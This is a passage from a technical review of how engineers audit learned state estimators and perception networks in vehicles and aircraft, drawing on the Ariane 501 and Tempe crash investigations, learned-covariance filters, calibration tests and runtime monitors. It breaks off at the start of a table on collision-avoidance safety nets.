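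The number, called the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. When the value passed that limit, the backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same within a tenth of a second. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position.

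Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of failure, and protected four. A target of 80% for the computer's maximum workload discouraged them from protecting all seven. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For one of the three, the horizontal bias, this was true on Ariane 4, which used practically the same software, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables.

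The calculation was also useless by the time it failed. It was part of a function that aligned the unit before launch, and its filter equations assumed the rocket was standing still at a known position. After lift-off, the function treated the rocket's movement as sensor error. On Ariane 4, it kept running after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart a late countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function to keep running.

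The board took about five weeks to reach its conclusions. Its members could read the code, find the range assumption and the reasoning behind it, and compare both with the flight. Investigators also recovered the units' memory, and simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the failure. From this evidence the board made specific recommendations: to switch the alignment function off at lift-off, to put trajectory data in the specifications, and to identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies.

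Ariane 501 is good evidence that readable assumptions help to explain an accident, but much weaker evidence that they help to prevent one. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the assumption. It was also only partly visible, because the source code did not refer to any justification for it and, the board concluded, the amount of documentation had hidden it from outside reviewers.

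The accident also provides no comparison with learned software. A network trained on Ariane 4 flights might well have failed on Ariane 5 too. The board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the fault. Such a test needs no access to the code, so it would work just as well on a learned estimator, provided that it included the new trajectory.

### The Tempe crash

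On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the system's record of how it had classified her and the path it had predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
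| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the rules behind the system's predictions. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had classified the person as a pedestrian continuously. The system therefore treated a woman walking across the road as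 a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the road.

After the system identified the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The system was also designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. After that second, it began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

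Uber was relying on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

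Investigators could examine each of these rules separately, and Uber could change them separately. After the crash, it made the system keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake even when a collision is unavoidable. It also phased out the one-second delay. Reviewers can also notice when a rule is missing. Uber trained its operators for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, so a reviewer who compared that training with the system's list of pedestrian goals could have found the gap before the crash.

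The classifications were harder to correct in this way. The NTSB attributes the errors to the difficulty of identifying objects, which it calls "a challenging task" for any automated driving system. That is probably true, but it does not explain what in the lidar data made the system change its classification from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle". The system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

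The Tempe crash does not show that an unreadable classifier caused the death. If the system had used the woman's earlier positions, it might have predicted her path under any of the labels. The crash also does not show that written rules are safer, because Uber's own engineers could read the rules that investigators criticised.

The crash also shows how little an uneventful record can prove. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the area's ten-year crash history listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. By the rule of three, 50,000 passes without such an accident are compatible with a rate as high as one accident in about 17,000 passes.

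### The case against relying on stated assumptions

In both accidents, the vehicles crashed even though people could have read the assumptions that failed. This is a serious objection to treating written assumptions as a safeguard. False assumptions are also normal in estimation, according to NASA's navigation handbook. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that aviation's equations for protection levels appear to assume that all errors are independent, Gaussian and centred on zero, which is not always true.

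A precise number from such equations can create unjustified confidence. "A probability of 10⁻⁷" sounds much better than "no failures in 50,000 trips", although only the second is an observation. On Ariane 5, the partners' joint agreement may have had a similar effect by making the range assumption look settled when nobody had checked it against the new trajectory.

Cautious assumptions also have drawbacks. Pullen, Walter and Enge, in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, argue that cars, trains and ships do not need aviation's conservative treatment of satellite errors, and that removing it would give them smaller error bounds and more availability. A bound that is too large to use may not make anyone safer, because the driver or pilot has to fall back on something else, which may be worse.

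For raw images, there is hardly any choice between written and learned assumptions. Cima and colleagues consider it impossible to describe most aspects of an image with explicit parameters. In one of their 12-million-pixel photographs, a helicopter occupies a single pixel. A reviewer who required a written noise model for every pixel would in effect forbid cameras, and a car without them may be more dangerous than one that relies on a network nobody can interpret.

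The most persuasive objection is that a more accurate estimator may prevent more accidents. Suppose a classical estimator makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 trips and a learned one once in 50,000. Over a million trips, the classical estimator would make 100 dangerous errors and the learned one 20, so rejecting the learned one for being unreadable would cause 80 more. Testers could detect this difference without any assumptions about how either estimator works. In 300,000 trips each, they would expect 30 errors from the classical estimator and 6 from the learned one, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance if the two were equally good.

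This argument is convincing when the acceptable failure rate is high enough to test. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 trips fail, a developer needs about 30,000 independent trips without a failure, which a large fleet can make in days. At one in 10 million, neither estimator's record would be enough, and a reviewer has to rely on an argument about how the errors arise. Later data can at least show that a written assumption is false. If a network has learned something equally false, its operators may be just as overconfident, and they have no stated assumption to correct.

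Developers can limit what they give up by keeping the learned part small. Cima and colleagues recommend restricting the network to single images and leaving changes over time to a classical filter. Reviewers can then still examine a motion model, innovations and a measured R, but they cannot see how the network turns one image into one reading.

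## Learned uncertainty estimates and how they are checked

KalmanNet does not report the likely size of its error, but several newer designs add a trained covariance. An auditor can compare that covariance with real errors, as with any filter, but cannot trace it back to a bench test.

### Training on likelihood

To train a covariance as well as an estimate, engineers commonly minimise the Gaussian negative log-likelihood instead of the squared error. For an estimation error e and a reported covariance P, and without constants, this is

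loss = eᵀ P⁻¹ e + ln det P

The first term is the NEES, which becomes large when P is too small for the error. The second term rises with P, so the network cannot lower its loss by outputting a very large P everywhere. With one state and an actual error variance V, the average loss is V/P + ln P. Its slope, 1/P − V/P², is zero only when P = V.

In the scalar example, the filter reported a variance of 0.8 m² when the true variance was 2.72 m², which is 3.4 times larger. Its average loss would be 3.18, compared with 2.00 for the correct variance. If the reported variance were 3.4 times too large instead, the average loss would be 2.52. Overconfidence therefore raises the loss more than equal underconfidence, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the error. At a factor of ten, overconfidence adds 6.7 to the loss and underconfidence adds 1.4.

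*Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Kuang and Lin, 2025) recommends this loss for comparing filters because it covers both the estimate and its uncertainty. The paper shows that a filter can have a small error and good coverage (the share of true states inside its stated confidence regions) and still be suboptimal. The drawback for an auditor is that the loss has no pass mark. A value of 2.00 can be interpreted only by comparing it with another filter's value on the same data, whereas the ideal NEES is known in advance.

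A network can estimate its uncertainty only from information in its inputs. If nothing in the inputs showed that the sun was low, a network that processes camera images would minimize its loss by reporting the same average variance for every image. The loss does not constrain the variance the network reports for conditions missing from the training data.

### Recursive KalmanNet

Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive KalmanNet*, train on this loss at the French navigation company Exail. One recurrent network supplies the gain K, and a second helps to compute the covariance through Joseph's formula:

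Pₖ = (I − K H) A Pₖ₋₁ Aᵀ (I − K H)ᵀ + C Cᵀ

The first term carries the previous uncertainty forward using the written models and the learned gain. The second network outputs C, a matrix with zeros above its diagonal, and C Cᵀ represents the uncertainty that new noise adds. This formula does not need as many readings as states, unlike the one that recovers a covariance from KalmanNet's gain.

In the car's filter with the true values Q = 3.2 m² and R = 4 m², the gain settles at 0.58, and C² should be 0.42² × 3.2 + 0.58² × 4 = 1.9 m². Q = 0 and R = 5.7 m² would give the same value at that gain, so a reviewer who reads 1.9 m² in the log cannot tell how much comes from the motion and how much from the sensor.

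Writing the estimated covariance as C Cᵀ guarantees that no variance is negative, but not that the variances are accurate. Cholesky KalmanNet, an earlier design, also factorises its outputs, yet its average normalised estimation error squared (NEES) ranged from 3.2 to 27 in Mortada and colleagues' tests, against an ideal of 2. They attribute this to its training, which gave the covariance a weight of only 0.05 and the squared error a weight of 0.95.

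The tests simulated an object moving along a line at nearly constant speed. The noise in its position readings switched at random between two Gaussians, one with ten times the variance of the other. Recursive KalmanNet's average NEES was between 1.9 and 2.2 at all five noise levels, but a Kalman filter that used one average variance scored 2.0 at every level. The network's advantage was in accuracy, with a mean squared error about 23% lower than the filter's at the two highest noise levels and the same at the lowest. The training and test data had the same noise distribution.

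In a French paper also titled *Recursive KalmanNet*, the same group (Falcon, Mortada and colleagues, 2025) then tested three networks on 1,000 simulated series in which the noise's standard deviation jumps from 0.35 to 1.75 at step 75. One network had trained on series with such jumps, and the other two on series with constant noise.

| Estimator | Squared error, step 70 | NEES, step 70 | Squared error, step 80 | NEES, step 80 |
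|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with the true noise | 0.04 | 2.1 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| Kalman filter with a fixed noise of 1 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.32 | 2.5 |
| Network trained on the jump | 0.04 | 1.9 | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Network trained on noise of 0.6 or 1.5 | 0.04 | 1.4 | 0.38 | 3.3 |
| Network trained on noise of 0.19 or 1.91 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 0.37 | 2.8 |

With 1,000 series, chance should move the average NEES by only about 0.12. Before the jump, all three networks were equally accurate, but two of them estimated their own errors incorrectly. Falcon and colleagues explain that these networks reproduce covariances like those in their training data. The lowest noise level in the first network's training data was 0.6, so it overstated its error when the noise was 0.35. The other had learned 0.19 and understated its error.

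Falcon and colleagues conclude that accuracy generalises well, which is true at step 70. Just after the jump, however, the networks trained on constant noise had about two and a half times the squared error of the network trained on jumps, and were slightly less accurate than the Kalman filter with a fixed, incorrect noise value.

### Unscented KalmanNet and ensembles

*Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026) keeps the whole unscented Kalman filter and adds two networks. One scales the nominal noise covariances Q and R at each step, and the other makes a limited correction to the gain. Before training, both corrections are zero, so the design is an ordinary unscented filter. The loss combines the squared error with terms for the reported variances and the innovations.

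It was the most accurate of four estimators on three problems: a chaotic system, an oscillator whose stiffness suddenly changes, and a radar target that makes unannounced turns. In the radar problem, one reading in ten had a large extra error. KalmanNet followed those readings closely, so its typical position error on them was 355 m, almost exactly the same as the raw radar's. Unscented KalmanNet's error was 93 m and the unscented filter's was 115 m.

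The fourth test used recordings of 11 indoor drone flights. For each flight, Ko and Shafieezadeh trained on the other ten.

| | Unscented filter | Bayesian KalmanNet | Unscented KalmanNet | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position error | 0.55 m | 0.48 m | 0.43 m | 0 |
| NEES per state variable | 20.3 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| True state inside the 95% region | 2.8% | 53.9% | 91.2% | 95% |
| True state inside the 99% region | 4.4% | 63.5% | 96.3% | 99% |

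The unscented filter is a weak baseline for uncertainty. Because the drone's motion and sensor models are linear, multiplying all the filter's covariances by 20 would have brought its average NEES close to 1 without changing its estimates. An engineer could have found such a factor from the ten training flights.

Unscented KalmanNet's shortfall also grows in relative terms towards the tail. About 9% of true states lay outside the 95% region, nearly twice the stated 5%, and 3.7% lay outside the 99% region, nearly four times the stated 1%. This may be because its loss reduces the influence of extreme errors, which keeps training stable, but a safety assessor cares most about those errors. The held-out flights came from the same collection of indoor flights as the training data, so the test gives little evidence about performance on another drone or in outdoor wind.

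Bayesian KalmanNet gets its covariance from an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. It draws several sets of weights from a trained distribution and compares the resulting estimates. Engineers can also build an ensemble by training several networks from different random starting points. If each network outputs a variance, the total variance is the average of those variances plus the variance of the estimates. For example, if three networks estimate a car's position as 99, 100 and 101 m, each with a variance of 1 m², the total variance is 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 m².

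Disagreement among the networks can show that the training data did not determine the answer, but it cannot show an error they all share, and networks trained on the same recordings probably share many. If all three estimates were 5 m too far forward, the calculation would still give 1.67 m².

### The Schur-Neural filter

A network that outputs any gain it likes can produce strange covariances. With P = R = 1, Joseph's formula gives a variance of 1 − 2K + 2K² after the update, so a gain below 0 or above 1 makes the reading increase the uncertainty. Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Schur-Neural KF*, rule this out by construction. Their network corrects the covariance c between the predicted state and the reading, as well as a noise factor l, and the filter computes the rest. For one state and one sensor:

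S = c²/P + l², K = c/S, new variance = P − c²/S

Since S is at least c²/P, the new variance always lies between 0 and P, whatever the network outputs. Kim and colleagues prove the same for any number of states. They also prove that the correction, measured in predicted standard deviations, never exceeds the square root of NIS. In the scalar example, the 3 m innovation moved the estimate by 2.4 m, or 1.2 predicted standard deviations, which is below the square root of its NIS, 1.34.

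Both proofs are about quantities the filter reports. Like an ordinary Kalman filter, this filter reports more certainty after a reading even when that reading exposes a faulty motion model and should make an engineer less certain. The limit on the correction depends on S, which the network partly determines.

Kim and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated vehicles, one of which had correlated motion and sensor noise. No filter was given information about this correlation. In the two directions where it affects the readings, the filter's average NIS was 1.945 against an ideal of 2, and 95.4% and 99.1% of innovations were inside the 95% and 99% limits. A tuned extended Kalman filter had an average NIS of 1.49, which means it overestimated the uncertainty. These results assess the innovations in the directions where the researchers had introduced the correlation, not the covariance of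 the vehicle's state.

They then added faults to the test data by shifting all three direction readings by the same amount, between 15 and 19 degrees, at one step in ten. Each filter skipped readings whose NIS exceeded a limit that should reject 1% of valid ones. The Schur-Neural filter caught 93.7% of the faults, compared with 83.9% for the extended filter. The Schur-Neural filter also rejected 2.5% of valid readings and the extended filter 3.8%, both above the intended 1%.

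On the other vehicle, the Schur-Neural filter mainly made training more reliable. With 100 small training sets of 30 trajectories each, all of its runs succeeded, while 39 runs failed when the network corrected the gain directly. The Schur-Neural filter's average error was only 1.6% lower than the extended filter's, and its worst run was less accurate than the extended filter.

### A filter trained without ground truth

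Recordings of the true state are expensive, and many vehicles have none. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (Lee, Ahmed and Russell, 2026) instead applies the likelihood loss to the innovations, with S in place of P. A network adjusts the motion model and Q at each step, while R is a constant learned in training. In the flexible version, the network can output any valid Q. In the structured version, a damping rate and an acceleration noise for each axis determine both the motion model and Q.

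They tested both on recorded flights of three types of drone, with simulated errors of 10 cm added to the positions. They fitted the noise covariances of the comparison Kalman filter to the same data with the same loss, which makes it a fairer baseline than a filter with nominal values.

| | Position error | NIS (ideal 3) | NEES (ideal 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Kalman filter | 8.83 cm | 3.08 | 9.10 |
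| Flexible version | 8.43 cm | 3.12 | 15.55 |
| Structured version | 8.30 cm | 3.08 | 6.60 |

All three look almost equally good on NIS, the only one of the two statistics that an auditor could compute without ground truth. Yet the flexible version's errors were far larger than its uncertainty estimates implied. Most of the excess was in velocity, where its NEES was 12.2 against an ideal of 3. Its NEES for position was 3.3.

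Lee and colleagues prove a result that may explain this. In a constant-velocity model with time step Δt and a sensor that reads only position, every velocity variance can be lowered by d without changing the gains, estimates or innovations, provided that dΔt² is added to the position entry of Q and dΔt to the entries linking position and velocity. Only the reported velocity uncertainty changes. Within the range of d that keeps the matrices valid, no number of position readings can determine which value is right. The structured version avoids this ambiguity because its Q has only one free number per axis. The proofs assume constant parameters, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that they hold for a network that changes Q as it runs.

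The test flights were separate from the training flights but used the same drones and simulated noise. On a second, fully simulated set of flights, all the Kalman-based filters were underconfident. An auditor who had seen only that set would have expected underconfidence on the recorded flights, where the error was overconfidence.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a bound around any estimator's output without assuming that the errors are Gaussian or that the network is accurate. An engineer sets aside n examples with known answers and gives each a score, such as the size of the error divided by the reported standard deviation. For the bound to contain the true value with probability 1 − α, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest, takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and multiplies each new standard deviation by it. With 999 examples and 95%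 coverage, this is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 3.1, the bound extends 3.1 reported standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the old examples and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. With 999 old examples, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. Readings from one drive are not exchangeable with those from another. An engineer can instead use only the largest score from each drive, but then needs 999 drives. Driving in a new city or with a new camera also breaks exchangeability. Weighted versions of the method allow for a known change in how often each driving condition occurs, but someone has to state that change, which then becomes an assumption to audit.

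Even when the condition holds, the method guarantees coverage only on average. If one drive in ten is foggy, coverage of 98% in clear weather and 68% in fog still gives 95% overall. Bounding rare errors also requires many examples. For α = 10⁻⁷ the method needs at least 9,999,999. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of examples, so the only valid bound is infinite.

### What an auditor can rely on

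The claims in this table differ in how engineers know them and in what they require of future data.

| Claim | Basis | What it assumes about future data |
|---|---|---|
| A factorised covariance has no negative variances | proof | nothing |
| A reading never raises the Schur-Neural filter's reported uncertainty | proof | nothing |
| The likelihood loss is lowest when the reported and real error covariances agree | proof | the same distribution as in training, and training that finds the minimum |
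| A conformal bound holds with the stated frequency | proof | exchangeability with the set-aside examples |
| Unscented KalmanNet's 95% region contains 91% of true states | 11 drone flights | similar flights |
| Recursive KalmanNet's average NEES is close to 2 | simulation | the same noise as in training |

The two claims that require no assumptions about future data don't describe the size of the real error. Any claim about real errors depends on future data resembling past data in some way. A measured R has the same limitation, but an auditor can repeat the bench test of that one sensor in the new conditions. A learned covariance depends on the sensor, the motion, the training data and the weights, so the auditor has to test the whole estimator again.

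A safety case can therefore use a learned covariance as a result that needs its own evidence, but not as a premise with a physical source. The ordinary consistency tests supply much of that evidence if the auditor applies them to each condition separately. In the noise experiment, the network trained on noise of 0.6 or 1.5 had an average NEES of 2.35 over the two steps. This average hides that the network was too cautious before the jump and seriously overconfident after it.

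Some designs still allow a partial audit. Unscented KalmanNet can scale each nominal variance only by a factor between 0.1 and 50. For a drone whose velocity noise had a nominal standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the learned value could therefore range from roughly 0.03 to 0.7 m/s. A reviewer can compare that range with measurements, narrow it and retrain the network.

### Calibration in changed conditions

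Object detectors have been tested in bad weather on a larger scale than these filters have. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A detector gives each object it reports a confidence between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error is the average gap, across groups of detections with similar confidence, between the confidence and the share of detections that were correct. The table gives this error for three of the detectors, along with the fall in their detection accuracy (mean average precision) at night.

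| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Fall in accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 63% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 50% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |

DETR's confidence was wrong by 44 percentage points on average in clear weather, and darkness raised this to 58. YOLO11m's calibration error was low and fell slightly at night. This is weak evidence of safety because the error excludes missed people, who have no confidence score, and YOLO11m found only 36% of the people in the night images, compared with 55% in the clear ones. The low error may also reflect many detections with a confidence near zero, almost all of them wrong, which count as well calibrated.

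YOLO11m's accuracy at night fell by 22% for cars, 35% for people and 91% for trucks, although the night images contained only 22 trucks. Mahin and colleagues do not break down the calibration error by class, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the model's confidence was right for people. The clear images came from a different dataset than the other images, so differences in cameras and roads may explain part of the change.

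Engineers often repair calibration after training by fitting a correction on set-aside data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues in which such a correction improved a detector's calibration on images with added fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately because of the fog. The researchers set the confidence thresholds using ordinary images, so the thresholds did not guarantee any particular rate of missed objects in fog.

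Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, argue that standard corrections to uncertainty estimates treat every input alike and fail when conditions change. Their detector finds objects in three dimensions and reports a variance for each object's position and size. A separate model measures how closely the detector's internal description of an object resembles those of correctly detected training objects, and the method uses this similarity to adjust the reported uncertainty. With both cameras and lidar, the method was better calibrated than standard corrections in familiar and changed conditions. The researchers average each score over object classes, because common classes would otherwise hide errors on rare ones.

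The adjustment helps only when a change makes objects look unlike those in the network's training data. If a camera is knocked slightly out of alignment, every car's estimated position could shift half a metre to the left while the cars still look normal, so a reviewer should test that case separately.

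## Runtime monitors and conventional backup channels

A developer can also leave a learned estimator unexplained and base the safety claim on simpler components around it. A runtime monitor checks the estimator during operation, and a switch activates a conventional fallback when a check fails. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex, highly optimised controller. A second controller, based on the control laws of the 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

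An assessor of such a system does not need to know how the network works, but the developer has to show that the monitor detects dangerous failures in time and that the fallback can then handle them.

### The signal path

Suppose a network estimates from camera images how far a car is from the centre of its lane. A monitor predicts the same distance from the previous estimate, the wheel speeds and a gyroscope. If the estimate and the prediction differ by more than 0.3 m three times in a row, the monitor triggers a fallback, which brakes the car to a stop using the gyroscope's heading. The car is travelling at 20 m/s on a straight road with 0.85 m of free space on each side.

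| Stated assumption | Sideways error it allows |
|---|---|
| Threshold: the monitor accepts disagreements of up to 0.3 m | 0.30 m |
| Delay: detection and switching take 0.4 s, while the car drifts at up to 0.5 m/s | 0.20 m |
| Fallback: the car stops within 50 m with a heading error of up to 0.5° | 0.44 m |
| Total | 0.94 m |

By this calculation, the design fails because the total exceeds the free space. Braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² would shorten the stop to 33 m and reduce the total to 0.79 m. A reviewer can test each row separately by replaying recorded drives, timing the response to injected faults and braking on a test track.

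The first row holds only for sudden errors. If the network's estimate drifts by a centimetre per image, each estimate stays close to the prediction made from the previous one, and the error can grow well past 0.3 m without triggering an alarm.

A reviewer can also find unexpected behaviour in a switching rule by arithmetic. *Online Learning of Robust Legged Odometry with Minimal Exteroceptive Supervision* (2026) gives a walking robot's motion estimate a health score between 0 and 1. Two counts of tracked features contribute up to 0.45 and 0.20, and low velocity uncertainty contributes up to 0.35. A score below 0.40 means "unusable". With plenty of features, the score is 0.65 even if the reported velocity uncertainty is enormous, so the estimate counts as "degraded" rather than "unusable".

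### ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out this architecture for aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones. ASTM is an international standards organisation. Besides the monitor, switch and fallback, F3269 requires an input manager, which checks data before the other components use them. The designer must also:

- define the bounds within which the aircraft is safe, and a tighter threshold that triggers the fallback
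- quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery
- work out where the monitors and fallbacks are effective, and use the system only there

For the last of these, F3269 gives a formula:

coverage = (all conditions that some fallback can handle) ∩ (all conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour)

The symbol ∩ means the conditions in both sets. If the car's monitor works only in daylight and its fallback works only on straight roads, the system covers only straight roads in daylight.

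One of the standard's examples is a system, fitted to US Air Force F-16s, that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The "unassured function" in that example is the pilot. The system needs the aircraft's position to detect the danger. When the unassured function is the position estimator, the monitor needs trustworthy position information from another source, and providing it is often the hardest part of the design.

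Aviation grades the rigour of development from level E to level A, the strictest. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the draft of the standard's 2021 edition, under which the components around a function must meet the level that the function's role demands. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that, even with level A components around a learned function, current processes would still require at least level C for the function itself, detection of all its failures in all operating conditions, and assurance that none of them can disable the monitor. They think isolating the monitor could meet the last requirement, but doubt that anyone can meet the other two for a neural network.

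### A monitor for vision-based landing

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts RAIM, a consistency check used in satellite receivers, to a camera. A network locates the four corners of a runway in an image. For each corner, it scores every cell of a coarse grid, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the cells' positions. This average can fall between cells, so it can be finer than a pixel. The network also learns to output a standard deviation for each coordinate by training with a Gaussian likelihood loss.

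Because the runway's real dimensions are known, a solver can find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners. The monitor then calculates where the corners should appear from that position and orientation, divides each coordinate's discrepancy by its standard deviation, and adds up the squares. Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the stated uncertainties are right, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and a limit of −2 ln 0.01 = 9.2 then rejects 1% of good images.

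Valentin and colleagues tested three standard networks and found average errors of 0.50 to 0.80 pixels, compared with 1.46 to 10.59 pixels for the same networks with an ordinary output layer. The software processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. They describe training on a random 80% of the data and validating on the rest. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dataset but keeps all the images of a runway in the same subset, because they are too similar for a random split to be a fair test. Errors on an unfamiliar runway may therefore be larger than those Valentin and colleagues report.

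To test the monitor, Valentin and colleagues altered the predictions as if the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. In their plot, the altered cases are clearly separate from the normal ones. This is encouraging, but they tested only one large, artificial fault and give no miss or false-alarm rate.

The monitor also depends on the learned uncertainties. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing the standard deviations by about 20% to calibrate them fully. Without that correction, a limit set to reject 1% of good images would reject about 4%. At 30 images a second, that is 73 false alarms a minute instead of 18, although they would probably come in clusters. Overstating the uncertainty, usually the cautious mistake, is dangerous here because the monitor would miss more faults.

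The check cannot detect some errors at any setting. If the network shifts all four corners by the same amount, the result looks almost the same as a slight turn of the camera, so the solver finds an orientation that fits. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and fails when the correlation is perfect. An independent measurement of the aircraft's orientation would help, because it would leave only three unknowns to fit to the eight coordinates.

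### Out-of-distribution detection

A monitor can also examine the inputs instead of the estimate. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor and build one of each for runway detection:

- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the aircraft is in the written set of conditions the network is meant for. Theirs checks position and orientation, for example that the runway is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away.
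- An out-of-distribution monitor looks for images unlike the training images. Theirs measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network is making a mistake. Theirs compares the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections.

The ODD monitor is the easiest to audit because its limits are written rules. But the domain also requires clear daylight, which the monitor cannot check because the dataset has no weather information. Fog added to an image would not trigger it. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images met the domain's limits on position and orientation.

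The out-of-distribution monitor's limits are explicit too, but they come from data. If each of the four ranges excludes 1% of ordinary images and the properties are independent, the monitor will reject 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of them. Unfamiliarity also only roughly predicts errors, since a network may handle an unusually bright image well and fail on one that looks ordinary. Fenn and colleagues add that many out-of-distribution detectors are themselves trained, so a developer who relies on one has a second learned component to justify.

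### Cross-checks and measured error rates

A runtime monitor can compare the network's estimate with that of a classical filter running alongside it. Suppose the network's position error has a standard deviation of 1 m and the filter's 2 m. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the difference between the estimates has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 m², and its magnitude is below 5.8 m 99% of the time. A filter this coarse can catch only gross errors, so it is of little use for keeping a car in its lane. If both estimators use the same sensor and are 10 m wrong in the same direction, the difference is zero and the monitor misses the error.

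A disagreement between two estimators also does not show which is wrong. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026), in *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, ran three estimators on a drone and labelled one as faulty when it disagreed with the other two and those two matched to within 0.2 m/s. They used these labels, with some corrections by hand, to test a monitor that needs only one estimator's output. The monitor raises an alarm when the velocity estimate contains too much rapid fluctuation, which tends to happen when the sensors contradict one another. All three estimators were conventional, but the monitor treats them as black boxes, so engineers could try it on learned ones.

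*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tests a driving monitor called FAME, which can detect, for example, that a nearby pedestrian has vanished from the network's output without leaving the area. The table compares FAME's results with those of the velocity monitor.

| Monitor | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FAME, simulated driving | 2 of 31 | none in 100 normal runs |
| Velocity fluctuation, lidar estimator | 42% | 16% of alarms |
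| Velocity fluctuation, camera estimator | 40% | 29% of alarms |
| Velocity fluctuation, radar estimator | 49% | 39% of alarms |

None of these miss rates is near one in 1,000. The samples are also small. Two misses in 31 are consistent with a true miss rate of about 21%, and zero false alarms in 100 runs are consistent with a true rate of 3.6% per run. Both of FAME's misses occurred when the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Like the lane monitor, the velocity monitor has trouble with slow drift.

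Other designs correct the estimate instead of switching it off. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses recorded data to calculate the set of true states that could have produced each network output. In 54 simulated drives, the network alone was safe in 9, and the correction made another 33 safe. A sound proof guarantees safety if the true state is always in the calculated set, but this stated assumption was false in the remaining 12 drives.

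### Safety nets

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that catches every error within its domain. The monitor, called a safety net, is a table of every input for which a network gives the wrong answer. The system checks the table first and uses the network only if the input is not there.

Christensen and colleagues applied the method to two simplified collision-avoidance systems, which tell pilots to turn, climb or descend. A table already holds the correct advice for every situation, but it needs at least 4 GiB of memory, too much for current aircraft computers. The networks are a compressed version of this table. They ran the networks on every entry in the table and stored the mistakes.

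| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
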